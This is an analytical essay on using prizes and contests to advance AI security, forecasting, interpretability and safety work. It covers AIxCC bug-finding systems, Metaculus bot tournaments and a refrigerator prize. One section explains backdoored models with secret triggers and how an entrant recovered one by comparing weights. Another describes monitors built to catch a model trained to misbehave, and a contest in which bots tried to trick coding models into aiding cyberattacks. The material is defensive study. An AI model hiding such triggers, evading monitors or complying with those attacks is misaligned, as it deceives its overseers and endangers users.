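OSS-CRS is a framework for running cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. It accepts any project in the format used by Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which covers more than 1,000 projects.

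Suppose the maintainers of an image library want to try two systems, one that finds flaws and one that patches them. They write a single file that gives each system a share of the processor and memory and a budget for language models. OSS-CRS first builds the systems' own tools, which it can reuse on other projects. It then compiles the library as those tools require and runs the systems.

When the first system finds an input that crashes the library, it saves the input as a file in a folder. OSS-CRS copies the file to a shared folder, ignoring exact duplicates, and the patching system picks it up. To test a patch, OSS-CRS applies it to a saved copy of the library, recompiles the parts that changed, tries the crashing input again and runs the library's own tests. If one system fails, the other can keep working with the files it already has.

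All requests to language models go through one gateway, which blocks further requests from a system once it has used up its budget. Chin and colleagues say that a run without such limits can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

This design addresses all three problems. Teams share one set of basic services, the maintainers can use their own computer, and systems can exchange files without depending on how the others work. But somebody still has to adapt each system. Team Atlanta took a little over eight working days in total to adapt three flaw-finding parts of Atlantis. Outsiders would probably need longer, since the team already understood the code.

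The researchers left out some pieces, including a technique for calculating inputs that would reach a particular part of a program. The technique had caused compatibility problems and contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results in the contest. As with Netflix, much of what a team built to win wasn't worth keeping.

#### Ten new bugs

Chin and colleagues ran the adapted Atlantis on eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost 2 million lines of code. Each project got up to 24 hours on half of a 32-core machine and a $50 budget for language models. By comparison, Team Atlanta had spent about $2,000 per challenge in AIxCC.

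The system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded about the other six. These results are good evidence that Atlantis can work without the contest's cloud setup, but weaker evidence that it is better than simpler tools, because they don't include a comparison with a plain fuzzer run for the same time on the same projects.

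OSS-CRS also needs a project to have at least one harness, so it helps most with projects that already have some fuzzing. According to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, Theori's system may eventually be useful for projects without fuzzing because it relied on language models instead.

### What the teams found later

Teams have used their systems to find many more flaws since the contest. Woeste gives these totals:

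| Team | Place in AIxCC | Flaws found since | Projects | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4th | 62 | 26 | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 1st | 25 | 16 | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6th | 22 | Linux kernel and others | Total not given |

These 109 flaws are about four times the number that all seven systems together found by accident in the final. The fourth-place team has reported more than twice as many as the winner. It may have spent more time looking or chosen easier projects, so its system isn't necessarily better. But a sponsor who had supported only the three prize winners after the contest would have missed more than three quarters of these flaws.

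In each case, the people who ran the system had helped to build it, so the totals don't contradict Chin and colleagues. Use by outsiders would be better evidence that publishing the code had worked.

OpenSSF is trying to encourage that. It now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, has accepted a third tool, and runs a group in which former rivals discuss their work. Hosting gives a project a neutral home that doesn't depend on one university laboratory, but it doesn't guarantee users. OpenSSF advised the contest's organisers and now promotes the tools, so it has an interest in their success.

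#### Winning over maintainers

The teams began sending in bug reports when many maintainers were tired of AI-generated ones. Chin and colleagues mention that curl, a widely used data transfer program, had closed its bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them valid bugs without patches.

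Some maintainers thought it too aggressive for a stranger to submit an AI-written patch directly to a project's queue of proposed changes. OpenSSF's group suggested reporting the flaw first, explaining how the system had found it, and attaching a patch for the maintainers to consider.

Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the OSS-CRS team manually reviewed 630 AI-generated patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong. Picking the most promising patch from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system, but people still have to review the patches.

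The Fuzzing Brain team had more success with CUPS, a common printing system. The CUPS maintainers accepted some of the patches, and the team helped write new harnesses. The harnesses may be the most durable part of the team's contribution, because people can keep running them with an ordinary fuzzer even if nobody runs FuzzingBrain again.

### The $1.4 million for integration

At the AIxCC final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered teams $1.4 million to integrate their systems into infrastructure software, including hospital systems. Six months later, Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on the contest, said on the OpenSSF podcast that DARPA was paying additional rewards to teams that could show their systems worked on real open-source projects. Those rewards probably come from the $1.4 million. Neither account gives the amount teams have received or names a hospital that uses one of the systems.

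The two descriptions reward somewhat different things. A team can show that its system works by finding a flaw in the Linux kernel. To integrate the system into a hospital's software, the team would have to persuade the hospital or its supplier to run it, train staff to use it, and fix it when it breaks. ForAllSecure's experience suggests that this takes years, and $200,000 per team would pay for only a small part of it. The discoveries since the final are what one would expect if the rewards were for demonstrations.

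### Competition from general-purpose models

A maintainer could also ignore the contest systems and ask a general coding assistant to look for flaws. It isn't clear how many have done so, but general-purpose agents have already taken over some of the work within OSS-CRS. The three parts of Atlantis that Chin and colleagues adapted only find flaws. The only patching system among the five they list is ClaudeCode, a new component in which a language-model agent writes the patches and OSS-CRS tests them. Adding it took about one working day. They don't list Team Atlanta's own patching system, which uses several cooperating agents.

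Finding flaws is harder to hand over completely to a general agent, because it helps to run a program millions of times, which a fuzzer does with little compute. But a general agent can run a fuzzer too, and if it learns to do this well, a specialised system may have little to add.

Better models also improve the contest systems. In OSS-CRS, a system refers to a model by a general name and the user chooses which company's model to use, so the user can replace an old model by editing a settings file. The most useful comparison would give a plain agent and a contest system the same model, projects and budget, then count the flaws each finds and the correct patches each produces. Team Atlanta plans a benchmark for comparing systems under controlled conditions, which could be used for this comparison.

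The infrastructure seems less likely to become obsolete than the systems, because somebody has to compile the program, repeat the crash and run the tests whichever model writes the patch.

### Who uses contest-built environments

The clearest example of a developer using environments from a public bounty programme is the programme's sponsor, Prime Intellect. It said in October 2025 that it had been training and testing its model INTELLECT-3 on environments contributed by the community. It didn't say how many of the 400 environments it had used or how much they had improved the model. Because Prime Intellect had chosen which environments to pay for, its use of them is weaker evidence of their value than use by a competitor would be.

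METR bought tasks to measure models, not to train them, so it wanted contributors to keep the tasks private. If the tasks ended up in a training set, that would be a failure of the programme. The programme should be judged by whether its tests inform decisions about a model.

Because SafeBench entrants generally had to publish their work, a developer can use a winning benchmark for testing, training or both. But if it trains a model on the published questions, a high score on them becomes weak evidence of safety.

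#### Secrecy and exclusivity

Sponsors find it hard to learn whether anyone has trained on their environments, because AI companies treat their training material as a trade secret. A company could download a public environment and train on it without telling anyone. The builder would see only one more download, which could just as well have come from a student looking at the code.

Developers, however, pay a premium for exclusive environments, which suggests that they value the advantage over competitors as well as the skill. A public environment offers no such advantage. A developer may still use it because it's free, but has less reason to spend its engineers' time on making it work. This matters less for a safety-relevant skill, since a sponsor wants every model to have it.

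#### Formats and licences

A shared format reduces the work of adopting an environment. If 400 builders each used their own format and five developers each had their own training software, making every environment work for every developer would take 2,000 conversions. With a shared format, each builder and each developer would convert only once, for a total of 405 conversions.

Prime Intellect offers to cover academics' costs of testing models on a new benchmark if they build it with the company's toolkit, *verifiers*, and publish it on the company's website. These conditions make the site's collection easier to use, and they also draw people towards Prime Intellect's products. If *verifiers* and the rival format OpenEnv both become popular, builders will have to choose one or do some of the work twice.

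The Cyber Grand Challenge shows that an unusual format can make a contest's test programs harder to reuse. DARPA had good reasons to use its own operating system, which kept the contest simple, but researchers elsewhere would have had to install it to try the programs. Trail of Bits, with the help of two interns, made that unnecessary.

Licences can matter as much as formats. MIT Lincoln Laboratory offers the Cyber Grand Challenge archive for research and for hosting similar events. A company that wanted to train a commercial model on it might need legal advice on whether this counts as research. An open-source licence settles that question for the code, but may not cover everything else in an environment. A builder who copies questions from a textbook, for instance, can't give away the publisher's rights. A sponsor can avoid this problem by checking where the material came from before paying.

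### Paying for each refrigerator sold

A sponsor who wants contest results to be used could pay for their use directly, as American electric utilities tried to do with their refrigerator prize in the 1990s. The utilities wanted a model that used at least 25 percent less energy than the 1993 federal standard allowed and contained no CFCs, coolants that damage the ozone layer. Many people expected these goals to conflict because the replacement coolants seemed less efficient.

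Fourteen manufacturers sent in proposals. The utilities chose two finalists to build prototypes, and in June 1993 they selected Whirlpool as the winner. According to Lee and Conger's *Market Transformation*, an evaluation by a US national laboratory, Whirlpool agreed to distribute 250,000 of the refrigerators in the areas served by the 24 utilities. The utilities had committed a little over $30 million, or about $120 per refrigerator.

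To be paid, Whirlpool had to show where each unit had gone. Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, describe how Whirlpool charged shops a slightly higher wholesale price and refunded the difference when they reported the sale. The refund gave shops a reason to send in accurate records, and this tracking system reportedly helped Whirlpool win the contest.

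#### How the prize worked out

The prize did speed up the technology's development. Whirlpool was already developing many of the components but put them into production much earlier than planned. Frigidaire, the other finalist, suggested that the contest had halved its usual 18-month development time.

Whirlpool reportedly sold 30 to 35 percent fewer refrigerators than the target, which would be about 162,500 to 175,000, and stopped production before the July 1997 deadline. Williams writes that Whirlpool never collected the prize, but this seems true only of the full amount. Lee and Conger, writing while the programme was still running, describe the utilities as paying Whirlpool for each refrigerator. At $120 each, it would have received roughly $20 million.

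Price was the main obstacle. Lee and Conger interviewed dealers and estimated that the refrigerator would make up about 30 percent of sales in its category if it cost no more than similar models. Each extra $100 would reduce that share by about 10 percentage points, bringing it to zero at $300.

The utilities paid the manufacturer and left it to get the refrigerators into shops at ordinary prices, but some dealers charged more. One utility also gave customers a $120 rebate, which dealers found very effective. Lee and Conger estimated that a rebate of that size would raise the market share of a refrigerator costing $150 extra from 15 to 27 percent. A Whirlpool manager later said he preferred rebates to another contest, partly because they didn't require an expensive tracking system.

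Whirlpool also faced problems it couldn't control. Energy prices fell, which made an efficient refrigerator less attractive. Whirlpool couldn't advertise the model nationally because the programme covered only parts of the country. Davis and Davis say that the manufacturers' trade association successfully lobbied to delay stricter efficiency standards from 1998 to 2001, and that Whirlpool reportedly left the association in protest. They suggest that the losing contestants had a motive to weaken the market for the winner's product.

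#### Whether the market changed

When Whirlpool won, no major manufacturer sold a refrigerator that met the 25 percent target. By January 1996, several manufacturers together sold more than 75 CFC-free models that met it. Some of these companies were probably responding to Whirlpool.

Lee and Conger found that the average efficiency of large side-by-side refrigerators improved by about 5 percent a year after the contest, about the same rate as before the 1993 standards began to affect the market. Those standards accounted for almost half of the improvement between 1988 and 1996.

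Lee and Conger thought the gains in Whirlpool's other models were unlikely to disappear when the payments stopped. One of those models was the Energy-Wise, a near copy of the winning refrigerator that Whirlpool sold elsewhere in the country without a subsidy. BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators* reports that the company suspended nationwide sales of the model because too few people bought it, probably due to its $1,500 price. A Whirlpool spokesman had already told Lee and Conger that the company could easily remove the efficient components after the programme.

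The contest may have had a more lasting effect on regulation. According to one participant, people negotiating the next federal standards cited Whirlpool's refrigerator as proof that an efficient CFC-free model was affordable to make. A prize can therefore influence what governments require even if few customers buy the winning product.

#### Paying for the use of AI tools

For patching systems, the nearest equivalent to a refrigerator sale is a repair that a project's maintainers accept. At $10,000 each, the 45 repairs credited so far to the Fuzzing Brain team and Team Atlanta would cost $450,000, about a third of the $1.4 million. Maintainers already keep public records of accepted changes, so the sponsor wouldn't need a tracking system like Whirlpool's.

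Teams would then look for projects with many easy flaws, and they might send maintainers a lot of doubtful patches. The sponsor could publish a list of important projects and pay maintainers to review patches, whether or not they accept them. The sponsor would also be better off paying every team that meets the standard. Lee and Conger recommend this for future programmes because relying on one manufacturer is risky, though they were unsure whether paying every such team would push the technology as far.

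The use of environments is harder to track, because the developer knows whether it has used one but the builder usually doesn't. A sponsor could offer developers computing credits for reporting their models' scores on a held-out test before and after training. This would work like the refund Whirlpool gave to shops, which gave them a reason to report each sale.

Credits would also help cover the computing needed for training, which can cost more than the environment itself. An extra $5,000 for the builder might pay for better instructions or a more convenient format, but it wouldn't reduce the developer's computing bill.

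## Which safety-relevant skills suit a contest

A skill suits a contest if success is much easier to check than to achieve, if contestants can work on it in public without doing harm, and if the goal will still matter when the contest ends.

Delaney assesses several fields of AI safety, mainly by whether anyone could check the results. He is most hopeful about hardware that verifies how people use computing power. He thinks policy work is a poor fit, because recognising a good policy idea can be harder than having one. He doesn't discuss forecasting, which has had regular contests since 2024.

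### Forecasting

Forethought lists forecasting among the most promising uses of AI for safety. Good forecasts of new technology would help people prepare for it, and rivals who trusted the same forecaster might agree more easily about what was coming. Forecasts also take little work to check. Once somebody has written a precise question, the organisers only have to wait for the outcome.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for AI forecasters. Its *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prizes at $175,000 a year, mostly from a $50,000 tournament every four months. Software writes and settles the questions for a $1,000 tournament every two weeks, which Metaculus (2026) expects to make that tournament's results slightly noisier.

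Metaculus scores a bot on a yes/no question by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the bot gave to the actual outcome, subtracting the average logarithm for the other forecasters, and multiplying by 100. To compare a team of bots with a team of people, it calculates 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ people's probability). Suppose the people gave an event a 90 percent chance and the bots gave it 80 percent. The bots score about −12 if the event happens and about +69 if it doesn't. The +69 reflects that they gave "no" twice the probability that the people did.

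This rule rewards honest forecasts. A bot that estimates an 80 percent chance but reports 95 percent will score about 14 points less, on average, than if it had reported 80. A contestant might still exaggerate if only first place paid, since a few lucky gambles can win a tournament. Metaculus reduces that temptation by dividing the prize money among several places. In late 2024 the winner received $9,658 and fifth place received $3,312, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*.

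#### Bots against professionals

The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then combined those bots' forecasts into a team forecast.

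Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did. At −0.26, the ratio is 1.003, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual forecasters are still human, though. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

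Comparing the bots precisely with experts takes much more work than scoring the bots. In the spring, the 95 percent range for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. To halve its width, Metaculus would need about 400 shared questions instead of 99, and ten professionals would have to answer all of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the people in the comparison had made their forecasts in 2024, working largely alone. It adds that AI systems may be copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

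Metaculus avoids comparing bots with old human forecasts because its professional forecasters compete at the same time as the bots. The bots can presumably still look up prediction markets. That doesn't matter to somebody who just wants a good forecast, unless no market covers the question.

#### What became of the bots

Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give different models the same prompt and a news summary. One of them won in early 2025, so no contestant had done better than a good model given a simple prompt. In spring 2026 Metaculus entered more than 60 of these bots and none reached the top ten, so the best contestants had by then improved on them. Winners used more research sources than other bots, and most of them averaged several forecasts for each question.

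Much of this work has stayed private. GreeneiBot2 came third in late 2024 and won in spring 2026, and its maker published a description but not the code. The best open-source bot came 11th. Metaculus requires prize winners to answer a survey about their methods but, unlike DARPA, doesn't require them to publish their systems.

Several bots now belong to businesses. Cassi, sixth in the spring tournament, led ForecastBench in July. Preseen, which entered the second- and fifth-placed bots, says it turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports. He also tried FutureSearch, a rival whose forecast took five minutes and cost $8. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De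 Neufville works with Preseen.)

If a good forecaster can make millions by trading, a $50,000 prize probably isn't the main reason anyone builds one. A safety funder could do more by choosing questions that traders neglect, such as whether a proposed safety rule would change what AI companies do. Good Judgment suggests a contest with questions from public and private decision-makers that cover a range of time horizons.

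Long-range forecasts are harder to reward. A forecast about 2036 will be easy to check, but not until 2036. A sponsor who wants long-range forecasts has to pay for accuracy over a few months and hope that it carries over to longer periods.

### Finding a hidden trigger

Somebody could tamper with an AI model so that it behaves normally until it receives a secret phrase. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, want to find such triggers. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 in a contest to find them. Jane Street had planted triggers in three very large models based on DeepSeek-V3 and in a small one for practice.

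The organisers know the answer, so they should be able to check an entry in only a few minutes by typing in the proposed trigger and seeing what happens. Preparing the puzzle cost much more. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). At $2 an hour, that would be $40,000, almost as much as the prize money.

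About 15 people solved the practice model, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully solved the other two, according to Jane Street's post-contest update, which tushard summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

#### How an entrant found one

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an entrant trained as an astrophysicist spent most of a month prompting the large models and studying their internal activity, with no conclusive result. On the last day, the entrant tried the simpler method of subtracting the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from the altered model's and checking which pieces of text the changes were most closely related to.

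In the first model, several of these were combinations of the letter O and full stops. When given the list, Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which a grid of live and dead cells changes by fixed rules. The entrant typed in a small grid, which turned out to be the trigger, and the model computed the next one.

This method depends on having the original model. A company that downloads a model of uncertain origin could use the method if it knows which public model somebody altered. The method would help much less with a model that learned bad behaviour during its main training, because there would be no clean copy to subtract. DARPA banned a similar shortcut in AIxCC.

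#### Answers that were nearly right

The practice model was supposed to recite the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi, but many other mentions of pi produced the same response. Some contestants therefore found something very close to the intended trigger and couldn't tell whether they had finished.

Another entrant, tushard, asked the first large model to write code for checking a password. The model's code normally compared scrambled versions of passwords, which is safer. It compared them as plain text when a system instruction said the year was 2025, but not when the instruction said 2026. This wasn't the planted trigger and may just have been an accident of how the model responds to small changes in wording. But a bank using the model would want to know about it, whether or not anyone had planted it.

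The contest could therefore be graded easily and objectively, but it tested a narrower skill than the one its sponsors presumably cared about. A future contest could offer a smaller prize for finding any harmful behaviour that is repeatable and absent from the original model. Judges would have to spend longer on those entries and would see many false alarms. For example, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* claims answers for all three large models, although Jane Street found that nobody had fully solved two of them.

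In a later contest with a $51,200 prize, the organisers added a safeguard by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the launch, according to *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*. The commitment hides the answer but lets anyone confirm later that the organisers didn't change it.

#### Would anyone have done it anyway?

Companies are working on the problem without a prize. In the month the Jane Street contest opened, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for hidden triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that tampered models tend to memorise the examples used to tamper with them, so the scanner can sometimes extract those examples. It also looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and output when a trigger is present. Running the scanner on Jane Street's two unsolved models would inexpensively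 test both the scanner and the puzzle.

Delaney likes the Jane Street contest but warns that interpretability changes direction quickly. A prize for improving a particular technique could become irrelevant within a year. A prize for finding a trigger is safer in this respect, because contestants can use any technique.

### Verifying how people use computing hardware

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to check that data centres were complying. Delaney mentions a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to refit data centres so that they can run existing models but can't train new ones. He suggests that a sponsor could promise to buy a set number of the devices needed, or offer a prize for a prototype that meets targets for cost and quality.

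He is optimistic because he is confident that such devices would be useful and because engineers can describe in detail what they should do. He also suggests prizes for zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that could let a data centre prove a fact about its work without revealing anything else. For example, it might prove that a job was below a size limit without disclosing the customer's model or data.

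A verification device is hard to test because it has to work against people trying to defeat it. A sponsor can easily measure its price and how much it slows the computers down, but can't list every way a determined operator might evade it. The sponsor could offer $5 million for a device and another $500,000 for each successful attack on it, and pay the builder in full only after six months without a successful attack. Making these attacks public would do little harm, since nobody would be relying on the device yet.

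Hardware also holds its value better than software as AI improves, because a more capable AI model may help design a verification device but can't replace one. Demand is less certain, because data-centre owners have little reason to install the devices without an agreement requiring them, so the sponsor might be the only customer.

### AI control and alignment research

Delaney places AI control between hardware and alignment. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. He suggests a contest in which entrants use a weak, trusted model to build a supervisor that catches harmful actions by a stronger model, which researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget.

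Any measure of reliability would need to count false alarms as well as missed attacks. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a supervisor catches 95 percent of harmful actions but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. People would have to review about 100 harmless actions for each harmful one. If the rules set only a detection rate, a supervisor that flagged everything would win. The contest should also test supervisors on several misbehaving models from different research teams, with some of the models hidden from contestants. Otherwise, contestants could build a supervisor that recognises only one model's patterns of behaviour.

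Alignment research, which aims to give models the right goals, is much harder to reward. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution in enough detail for a technical prize. He considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid when a varied panel of safety researchers agrees that somebody has solved the problem. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, so a single prize would leave most of the useful work unpaid. Annual prizes for the best paper would reward smaller steps, but judging them would take a lot of experts' time.

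A commenter on Delaney's post proposes judging each year's work repeatedly, with more hindsight each time. Ten successive annual juries would each award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. For work done in 2027, the first jury would decide in 2028 and the last in 2037. Covering ten years of work would take 100 awards and cost $1 billion.

Later juries would know which ideas had held up, which is an advantage over a panel that decides immediately. But researchers would have to wait for the money. The ten awards for one year's work total $100 million, which is worth about $61 million at the time of the work to someone who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, and $42 million to someone who could earn 20 percent. Researchers would also have to guess what ten future juries will admire. The commenter accepts that choosing the juries is the main difficulty.

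Delaney's hope that AI could help judge prizes looks premature for this kind of work. METR recently had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Alignment papers are similarly hard to judge because there is often no known correct answer to check them against.

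### When a defensive contest helps attackers

A contest that rewards people for finding software flaws also rewards them for building something attackers can use. Supporters of these contests reply that the sponsor can reward repairs more than discoveries, as DARPA did when it offered up to 6 points for a patch and 2 for proof of a flaw.

Points influence what engineers build, but not what other people do with the system afterwards. All the finalists' code is public, including that of 42-b3yond-6ug, whose system scored well for finding flaws but not for repairing them and would be useful to an attacker.

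A patch also protects only the people who install it. Suppose a system finds and repairs a flaw in a program that 1,000 hospitals use, and half of them install the update within a month. The other 500 are still exposed, and attackers can now read the patch to see where the flaw was. Systems also find some flaws that they don't repair, including about half of the unplanted flaws found in AIxCC.

A better argument for these contests is that AIxCC gave attackers less than its results might suggest. Attackers already have fuzzers and general-purpose models, and a standard fuzzer found more than half of the contest's planted flaws. Software developers can also scan a program before they release it, when outsiders can't yet see it. This advantage depends on developers using the tools, which is another reason to pay for adoption.

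Sponsors can also limit the risk by supplying a model built for the contest. The *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* paper describes a contest in which five teams built bots to trick coding models into helping with cyberattacks or writing insecure code, while five other teams defended the models. The defenders started from a model Amazon had built for the contest, so the attackers were not practising on a product that customers were using.

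Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) considered paying the public to find dangerous behaviour in AI models. It judged trials safe enough at the time but expected the risks to grow as models improved. It recommended reviewing each year whether the public should still take part, and suggested private contests for trusted testers as one alternative. Private contests reduce the risk but lose much of a prize's ability to attract unexpected people.

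Public contests of this kind may not be worth much risk if their criteria are vague. OpenAI's 2022 contest for feedback on problems with ChatGPT received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. A researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mostly blamed the contest's setup.

### How much AI improves during a contest

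METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's estimate in January, in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had been about 131 days for models since 2023. The table shows how much the horizon would grow during contests of different lengths:

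| Length of contest | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 7 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 48 times |

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that models can do would double about 6.7 times during a two-year contest. If models can do one-hour tasks when the sponsor announces the prize, they would be able to do tasks of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, when it pays the winner.

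These figures are sensitive to the doubling time, but one reanalysis suggests that METR's estimates of it are fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. If the 3.6-month figure changed by up to 10 percent, growth over two years would be between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

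A hundredfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model a hundred times more useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon for real work inside companies is much shorter. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's own figure. If both grew at METR's rate, the real-world figure would lag by about 18 months, but Naam finds that it is growing more slowly.

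Two years is enough time for a general-purpose model to overtake a specialised system. Metaculus estimates that good software around a forecasting model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. A sponsor who takes two years to get that software built could have got a better forecaster by waiting for a newer model. The software is still useful if it also improves the newer model, so contest rules should let teams switch models easily, even late in the contest.

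ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) similarly reports that Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and to giving those models image inputs.

#### Shorter contests and moving targets

A fixed threshold is especially risky. Suppose a plain coding assistant can repair 20 percent of a set of flaws, and a sponsor offers $1 million for a system that repairs 60 percent. If plain assistants reach 60 percent before the deadline, the sponsor may award the prize to a system no better than one available by subscription. The sponsor could instead require a system to repair 15 percentage points more of the flaws than a plain assistant using the same model, tested on the day of the final.

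Metaculus's four-month tournaments are a good length for software, because models improve by only about one doubling during each tournament and a team that does badly can try again in the next one. Each tournament also has new questions about future events, so models can't have memorised the answers. A sponsor of a patching contest would have to make new flaws for every round, which costs much more.

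Short contests still need a lot of checking, and AI is adding to that work. In an eight-week OpenAI contest, people tried to train the best small language model in ten minutes on eight chips. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions, almost all from people who used coding agents. When an entry broke the rules and scored well, other people's agents sometimes copied it. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, so it built an AI tool to select which ones its staff should examine.

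Rerunning all 2,000 entries would take about 2,700 chip-hours, or roughly $8,000 at $3 an hour. Having an expert spend an hour reading each one, at $100 an hour, would cost $200,000. AI makes entries cheaper to produce, so human checking becomes a larger share of a contest's cost.

#### Paying for tests

The faster models improve, the more sense it makes to pay for a test of a skill rather than a system that has it. Developers can use a good test to train or measure next year's model, while a system built around this year's model may be out of date by then. Forethought similarly argues that benchmarks can speed up progress by allowing automated training and giving developers a target.

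AI companies also can't yet leave this work to their models. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. That may change, but for now a sponsor who pays people to design tests is less likely to pay for work a model would soon have done anyway.

Tests become outdated too. METR wrote in January that its collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Suppose the hardest task in a new test takes a person 100 hours, and the best model has a horizon of 10 hours. At METR's rate, the model would have an even chance of completing that task after 12 months. If the sponsor spent two years collecting such tasks, the test would be too easy before it was finished. The sponsor would do better to buy tasks in small batches every few months, and to pay more for designs that people can make harder without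 starting again.
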